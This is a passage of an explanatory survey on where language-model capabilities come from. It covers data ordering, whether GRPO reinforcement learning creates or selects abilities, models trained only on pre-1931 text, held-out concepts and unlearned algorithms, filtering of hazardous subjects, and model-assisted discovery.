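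Tasks that researchers call easy may also not prepare a network for the next task. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method, Skill-it!, which links one skill to another only if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. The method tests for this dependence by changing the training data, and developers can use the links to choose the order in which to teach skills. However, it addresses training after the main pretraining stage, and nobody has mapped such links for a whole web corpus.

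The most promising results come from ordering data by kind rather than difficulty. For example, Aryabumi and colleagues found that models reasoned better when code came before text. The experiments that began with cellular automata or formal proofs are weaker evidence about order, because they added new data instead of comparing two orders of the same data.

The size of the weight updates also affects any comparison of training orders, because developers usually reduce it as training goes on. Text at the end of training then changes the weights less per token than it would have earlier, although less training follows that could overwrite its effect. A researcher who moves code from the end to the beginning therefore changes the order, the size of the updates from code, and the amount of later training that could overwrite them. Repeating the comparison with updates of constant size would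 help separate the effect of the order from that of the schedule.

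## Whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities or selects them

In reinforcement learning, a network produces much of its own training data. The developer supplies problems and a way to check answers, and the network generates the attempts. It can therefore learn only from successes it already has some chance of producing. Researchers disagree about whether such training can give a language model new capabilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

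### How attempts become training data

Much recent work uses problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs tests. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
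3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts gets at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight.

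### Abilities that a model shows rarely

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@10 is about 10% and its pass@100 is 63%. Someone who tested the model once would most likely conclude that it could not solve the problem, although it would probably solve it at least once in a hundred attempts.

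Researchers average pass@k over many problems, and training can raise the average for one attempt while lowering it for many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost problem B completely.

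### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They used problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

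The gap grew during training. These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
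| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model find correct solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones.

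By contrast, distillation (training a model on solutions written by a stronger model) raised performance well above the base model's at every k. The base network could therefore learn more than it had learned from reward. It seems to have lacked examples of better solutions, which its own attempts did not provide.

### Lucky guesses, short training and familiar problems

Large values of k can make a model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The base model also overtook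 the trained one in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky guesses may have exaggerated the effect, but they can't fully explain it.

Yue and colleagues probably made the base models look worse than they were by giving them no worked examples, which base models often need to answer in the right format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers claiming reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the base model when the base model's prompt includes such examples.

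Less varied answers explain only part of the decline. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the trained model still did worse than the base model at large k.

Two other objections are harder to answer. First, 450 training steps may be too few to produce new methods, though pass@256 was falling at that point. Second, the problems may have been too familiar. School and competition mathematics is common on the web, so the models had probably learned most of the methods they needed during pretraining. On MATH-500, for example, the base model solved 96% of the problems in 256 attempts, which left almost no room for reinforcement learning to improve on it.

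If a model has a capability only when it succeeds reliably, then reinforcement learning creates a capability whenever it turns rare successes into regular ones. The stronger claim is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it would practically never have solved before.

### What had to be in pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the stronger claim with models whose pretraining data they knew completely. They pretrained networks with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the networks with GRPO on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

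On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as the selection view predicts. Rewarding the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model had almost never solved the longer ones. The largest gain was 42%. Rewarding the model on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't work, presumably because it produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

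Selection can let a model solve harder problems if it happens in stages. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 10% of the time. It solves two-step problems in 1% of attempts and six-step problems in one in a million. If practice on the two-step problems raises its accuracy per step to 60%, it will solve almost 5% of the six-step ones. Training has rewarded only attempts that the model could already produce, but correct six-step solutions are now common enough to be rewarded too.

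Zhang and colleagues next varied what the model had seen in pretraining. Some problems were set in a common context, such as animals in a zoo, and others in a rare context, such as teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in the common context, but only two-operation problems in the rare one. The researchers then rewarded the model on both contexts at all lengths:

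| Share of the rare context in pretraining | Result on the rare context after reward |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | The model failed to transfer its skill |
| 1% or more | The model solved even problems with 20 operations |

The model needed some simple examples in the rare context, but not long ones, because it could combine the simple ones with procedures it had learned elsewhere. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, so the threshold may represent many documents. A larger model with more varied training might need a different share.

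Adding a stage of next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped. With total computation held equal, this stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A small amount of reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger amount worked better on longer ones. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy on the longer problems by another 4% to 5%.

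Other controlled experiments also show that knowing the parts of a solution is not always enough. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught a model two functions, f and g, separately. The model then learned from reward to calculate f(g(x)) without having seen any examples of the combination. Qu trained three small language models on similar tasks and found cases where this failed. Models that could reliably perform every part did not improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of worked combinations produced the first successes, and reward then improved the models substantially.

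Qu therefore recommends measuring, before training on reward, whether the model ever solves the whole problem within a practical number of attempts and whether it can do each part separately. If it can do both, reward will mostly amplify existing solutions. If it can do each part but never combines them, it may need easier problems, hints or examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that problems without any correct attempts need some outside structure before reward can help. If the model cannot do the parts, it probably needs more ordinary training first.

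### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 study, tested whether training on reward for longer changes the result. It argues that prolonged training can make a model solve problems that its base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). However, when a large model finds a new solution, it is hard to know whether its pretraining data contained something similar.

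Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer on an artificial grammar. The grammar has rules such as b → dff, which the model can apply in either direction. In pretraining, the model saw chains of single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol in at most 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit.

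Given 1,024 attempts at each of these problems, the base model solved only three of the 16 that needed one step too many, one of the 16 that needed two too many, and none of the 32 harder ones. After training on reward, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The trained model had learned valid shortcuts that never appeared in pretraining. For example, if the grammar allows "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts started to become common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500. A researcher who stopped after a few hundred rounds would have seen only better use of the original rules. Training rounds are not comparable between such different models, but the result supports the objection that short experiments can miss new methods.

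The new ability is narrower than the pass@k results suggest. The token limit made the problems hard, so the base model might have solved many of them step by step with a higher limit. Reinforcement learning taught the model a shorter procedure for something it could already partly do. This still goes beyond making an existing solution more frequent, because the base model almost never produced the shorter procedure.

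Failed attempts seem to have helped. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes. This improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem. For any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut, it pushes the model in proportion to

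(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature).

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate it, because it appears in half of the successes.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to simplify logical circuits. After training, it could find valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on one pattern that training had never required. This result matters more to the dispute because Qwen3-4B had ordinary pretraining, but simplifying circuits is still a narrow task with rules that a program can check.

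The type of training that comes before reinforcement learning may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found gains on GSM8K in both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning improved only pass@1. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the model learned new solutions, because the base models in the comparison by Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

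### Habits of checking and backtracking

Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-weight models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

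Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen. Solutions that showed the same habits but had wrong final answers worked equally well. Examples of equal length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so the improvement didn't come just from writing longer answers.

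They then used ordinary text to teach Llama the habits. They selected web pages about mathematics that contained checking, backtracking and similar behaviour, and had another model rewrite them as questions with worked solutions. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this material before reinforcement learning, and again matched Qwen. An equal amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits led to only limited improvement. This is good evidence that Llama needed the habits to improve much through reinforcement learning, at least within 250 steps. Llama might have developed them through longer reinforcement learning alone, and other tasks may depend on different habits.

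### When wrong rewards work

If reward mainly selects among existing behaviours, it might help even when it contains no information about correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it sometimes does. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
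|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards given at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't have taught Qwen2.5-Math any mathematics. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards and in over 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't.

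More frequent code explains only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a model that always used code would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards produced nearly twice that gain, so something else must also have improved.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to about 2.4% in one update. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches the upper limit, because even 100% would be a rise of only 11%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs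 are.

Memorisation may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to test questions leaking into the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate memorised answers, but it partly assumes this by treating questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its own training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But those datasets contain the problems used for reward, and the test questions could still have been in the pretraining data.

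Results on newer questions suggest that memorisation plays some part. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. If contamination raised Qwen's scores, it could also have helped base models reach high pass@k values in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

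Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. Researchers can check whether it does by repeating the experiment with random rewards and on other model families.

### Learning without human examples

A learner that starts with random weights has no useful behaviour for reward to select, so it offers a stricter test of what reward can create. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started this way and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It became stronger than the best existing programs. DeepMind's XLand agents, from 2021, learned to play many different games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained on problems that it set itself, is closer to current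 language models but began with a pretrained network. The learners got different things from their environments:

| Learner | Starting point | Where the tasks came from | What decided the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| XLand agents | Random weights | Software that generates worlds and games | Whether the agent reached the game's goal |
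| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Pretrained language model | The model's own proposals | A program that runs Python code |

AlphaZero disproves any general claim that reward can only bring out what earlier training put into a network. But the conditions for learning were unusually favorable. In Go, one side wins even if both play at random, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games. Its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, which kept the games at a suitable difficulty. AlphaZero also searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves that the search selected, which were often better than those the network would have chosen alone.

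Reward can also produce skills that carry over to new tasks. The XLand agents learned without any human demonstrations, and they could play many games that they had not trained on. The software supplied the physics, the goals and a very large range of tasks, and the training procedure chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The new games came from the same kind of world as the training games, so we cannot tell from this result whether such agents could learn something like mathematics.

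Yue and colleagues think language makes this kind of learning much harder. A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step of a long answer. A network with random weights would almost never produce a readable solution, let alone a correct one. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but it may also keep the model close to solutions it already tends to produce, since most departures from them are nonsense and receive no reward.

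The Absolute Zero Reasoner removes the human problems but keeps the pretraining. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. If it solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the proposal earns

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and nothing if s is exactly 0 or 1.

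A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore scores 0.75, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The formula gives the highest scores to the hardest tasks that the model can still sometimes solve. These resemble the problems at the edge of the base model's ability that worked best for Zhang, Neubig and Yue.

Training on these programming tasks raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. The code model started 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues' best model averaged 1.8 points higher across mathematics and programming than earlier models trained on human-written problems.

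The Python interpreter contains no mathematics beyond what it needs to run programs, so it can't have supplied most of the methods behind these gains. The model either found them in its own attempts or already had them from pretraining. These were also Qwen models, whose mathematics scores can rise even with random rewards. Training the same models on their own tasks with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the interpreter's checks.

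## What models can do when a subject is missing from their data

It would be easier to tell whether a model invented a method or remembered it if its pretraining text contained nothing on the subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) attributes a thought experiment of this kind to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The question is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

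### Relativity from the physics of 1911

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 combined these into general relativity, that text would be enough for an invention of that size, at least with that network and training method. If the model failed, the missing later text could be the cause, but so could a small network, a badly scanned corpus or too little time to work (Einstein needed about eight years and a mathematician's help).

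The result also depends on who picks the answer. If the model writes 10,000 theories and physicists find one that resembles Einstein's, the physicists have done part of the work, because nobody in 1911 could have compared the candidates with the right answer. The model would have to choose the theory itself, for example by calculating Mercury's orbit. Asking the model whether gravity might be a matter of geometry would also spoil the test, since the question contains the main idea. So would including a single physics book with a chapter added in 1920 in the training data.

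Hiding what a modern model knows does not work well, though it would be much cheaper. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove the later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) disguised the subject instead. It asked a model with 20 billion weights which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation, such as Einstein's relativity versus Lorentz's theory of the aether. Over five cases, two of them invented, the model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with every name replaced, where guessing gives 50%. But it got special relativity right all 12 times even without the names; the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the variables are called.

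### A model from 1930

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, they trained a second model on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

Researchers tested whether a model whose training data contained nothing about digital computers could learn to program. They gave several pairs of historical and web-trained models the Python problems in HumanEval, with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. The historical models did far worse than the web-trained ones, whose training text included code, but improved slowly with scale. Their correct solutions were all either simple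 one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies the encoder with occasional errors could also make the right change by chance in 100 attempts. Still, the test shows that a network can learn a little of a new formal notation from its context without any code in its training data. Writing longer programs seems to require either code in the training data or a larger model than these.

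talkie also did worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge. When the researchers dropped the questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. On core language understanding and numeracy, the two models performed similarly, so those abilities don't seem to depend on anything peculiar to the web.

### Missing subjects, bad scans and old prose

Scanning errors, as well as missing subjects, may explain the remaining half of the gap. Software transcribed all of talkie's text from scanned pages, and in one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned "emerald" into "e^merald". *Introducing talkie* reports experiments in which models learned only 30% as efficiently from such transcriptions as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues suspect that both the scanning and the mix of subjects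 hold talkie back. Training another twin on web text with the same kinds of scanning errors would help separate the two effects.

Old-fashioned language is another possible cause. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, going through it about two and a half times. They tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. They then removed the questions that required knowledge from after 1800 and had a modern language model rewrite 2,048 of the others in the style of the period. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". They also tested talkie, two modern models and GPT-1900, a smaller historical model:

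| Questions | TypewriterLM | talkie | GPT-1900 | Qwen3-4B (modern) | GPT-2 XL (modern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.1% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 65.9% | 48.8% |
| Modern topics removed | 36.2% | 51.2% | 32.3% | 66.2% | 48.2% |
| Rewritten in old style | 40.0% | 52.3% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 41.2% |

Removing modern topics from the questions made little difference to any model's score. Rewording the questions lowered the modern models' scores by 7 and 12 points and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about 4, while talkie's small gain was not significant. The rewording may have changed how hard the questions were, but that alone would not raise some scores and lower others. Part of the apparent lack of ability in GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM is therefore unfamiliarity with modern prose.

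talkie is clearly the stronger of the two larger historical models. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 35.6% and TypewriterLM 27.9%. Luo and colleagues see some reasoning ability in TypewriterLM's score, which is about the same as GPT-2 XL's, but guessing would give about 25%. The comparison also can't show what the text from 1914 to 1930 contributed, because talkie is nearly twice as large and trained on almost five times as much text.

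### How later text gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt. Roosevelt was already a prominent politician in 1930, so the name alone could have been a guess, but talkie also listed New Deal laws such as the Agricultural Adjustment Act. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but books can be misdated in a catalogue or contain a later introduction or footnotes.

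Such leaks may show up in a model's answer to one question but not another. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, asked whether a second world war was coming, answered that it was unlikely. Someone who asked only this question would have concluded that the filter had worked.

Luo and colleagues tested for leaks more systematically, with 1,744 questions about historical events from 1700 to 2025. They counted how often each model showed real knowledge of an event, even if it got the year wrong:

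| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The rates after the cutoff are low, but 0.9% is still about nine events. The models also failed to recall many events that their training text probably covered, so they may have trained on later text that the questions did not reveal. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals. The library catalogue dates a periodical by the year it began, so later volumes of a series that started before 1913 passed the date filter.

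Later training can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one current model to score talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they concede that this made its behaviour anachronistic in some ways. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely to words from the historical passage on which each answer was based. Even so, a test of invention should probably use the model from before any such training.

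This matters little for the Python test, since text from the 1940s contains no Python, but it would invalidate the relativity test. GPT-1900's developer is preparing a version for physics discoveries. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model includes some data from after 1900. The physics version therefore starts from a separate model whose training data was filtered more strictly.

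Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in summer 2026, and estimated they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) has since applied a historical cutoff to classical Chinese.

### Arithmetic without zero

Researchers can control the data much better by removing a single concept. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 sums with two to four numbers from 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20. They then tested the networks on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

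The researchers first trained some of the networks on English web text, after removing arithmetic and mathematical symbols from it and turning most numbers into words. None of the networks learned to handle zero, with or without this pretraining. Two open models with about a billion weights each also failed when they had to learn arithmetic with new symbols in place of the digits they knew.

The networks did learn once the training data included some sums with zero. With 64 such sums among the 10,000, the pretrained network got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A network without language pretraining needed roughly twice as many to do as well, and on average pretraining reduced the number needed by 48.5%. Words like "nothing" in the English text may have helped, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

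When the researchers held out each of the other digits in turn, the networks did best on those in the middle of the range and had about as much trouble with 9 as with 0. The researchers suggest that a network can place a missing 5 between 4 and 6 but cannot extend the series at either end. If so, the experiment is less useful as evidence about the concept of nothing than about the difference between filling a gap in the data and going beyond its range. The networks also could not write out intermediate steps, which might have helped.

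### Reinventing algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, asked whether models could recover 20 well-known algorithms. One was Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network such as a road map. Retraining a model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning:

1. They fine-tuned the model to give refusals when asked about one algorithm.
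2. They then trained it with GRPO. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training on other material was meant to preserve the model's general abilities.
3. They gave the model a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only with an algorithm about as fast as the missing one. It could run Python code, and after a failed submission the same model, acting as a checker, suggested what was wrong.

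They repeated this for every algorithm in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, with 128 trials at each level of help. These are the average success rates:

| Help in the prompt | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| The general idea | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| A description of each step | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Before unlearning, Gemma and the Thinking model could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, there were 9 of the 20 algorithms that no model found without help. One was Strassen's method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which Gemma could still program in 88% of trials when given a description of the steps. A relativity test would have to avoid giving that kind of help.

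The successes are hard to interpret because unlearning may suppress an algorithm without removing it. Gemma found Dijkstra's algorithm without help in 88% of trials, but it had still shown some knowledge of the algorithm in about a quarter of its answers to the unlearning tests. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, provides better evidence of reinvention. The Thinking model showed no knowledge of it in these tests but found it in 96% of trials. The model may have reinvented a simple idea, or it may have retained knowledge that direct questions did not bring out.

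Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on the ability to invent, since any remaining knowledge would raise them. But unlearning can damage a model, so a failure may come from the damage instead of the missing algorithm. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which it never recovered without help, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53%.

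They also tried a milder intervention that left the weights unchanged but prevented models from writing an algorithm's name. This lowered success rates by 23 percentage points on average. The models apparently use the name to retrieve the method, so solving such a problem normally involves a good deal of recall.

### Filtering out hazardous subjects

Developers who want a model to lack a dangerous ability can remove the relevant data before training or make the model unlearn it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training, and their models lacked the facts but kept their unrelated abilities. To see how long this would last, they fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after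 training. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining, so someone with the right documents and enough computing power could train the models for longer. The models could also use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, so filtering protects much less if a model can search the web or read a user's documents.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about football mentions a knee operation, for example, this method can remove the medical words and keep the rest. It reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did and harmed other abilities less. They estimate that it reduced their largest models' medical ability about as much as training with one 7,000th of the computation would have.

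Even if a model trained on data without a subject can answer a question about it after reading the relevant page, it might still be unable to plan a long project in that subject, because it would need to know what to look up. A test that includes the facts in the prompt would not reveal this.

Removing a subject before training gives better evidence of where a capability comes from than unlearning it afterward. If a model never trained on an algorithm and still finds it, the capability must have come from the rest of its data and training, provided that no relevant text leaked in. An unlearned model starts from weights that the removed material has already shaped, and that material may have helped other skills develop. The speed of relearning can show how much is left. If a few fine-tuning examples unrelated to the details of Dijkstra's algorithm brought it back, the model must still have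 had it. Unlearning is still useful for finding cases worth testing by retraining.

### Discoveries and facts seen only once

Another way to ensure that the answers aren't in the training data is to test a model on discoveries made after that data ends. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in materials science and genomics in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties or changes to DNA with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff.

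The researchers varied the share of monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training set. This share estimates how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 training statements occur only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source should be new. A model whose probabilities match its source would therefore give new statements a total probability of about 20%. Some of these will be true and others false. Under the paper's assumptions,

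probability of a discovery ≤ β × (share of monofacts + calibration error + sampling error),

where β is the highest probability that any plausible new statement has of being true. With a monofact share of 20%, a β of 0.5 and negligible errors, at most 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

As predicted, training sets with more monofacts led to more discoveries in both families of models, and the variety of the training data could not explain this. The theory also implies that these training sets lead to more false statements, because a model has to go beyond its training data to produce either a discovery or a false statement. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether models could discover new items of a familiar kind. Finding a new formula for a material after training on thousands of others is closer to filling in a missing digit than to replacing Newton's theory of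 gravity.

### New mathematics from frontier models

The strongest current models have contributed to new mathematical results. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, and a construction in which a solution to the equations of fluid flow breaks down in finite time. A model can't have memorised a proof that did not exist, so these results are evidence that models can do more than repeat their training text.

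New proofs by models don't show which training data the ability requires. The key step may have appeared in an obscure paper or a forum post, or the model may have practised on thousands of similar problems. Zeng and colleagues point out that companies do not publish the details of most of the best mathematical models, and that open models for proving theorems rely on very large amounts of training data, which is often artificial. Mathematicians can compare a new proof with the published literature, but not with the problems and solutions that a company generated for its own use.
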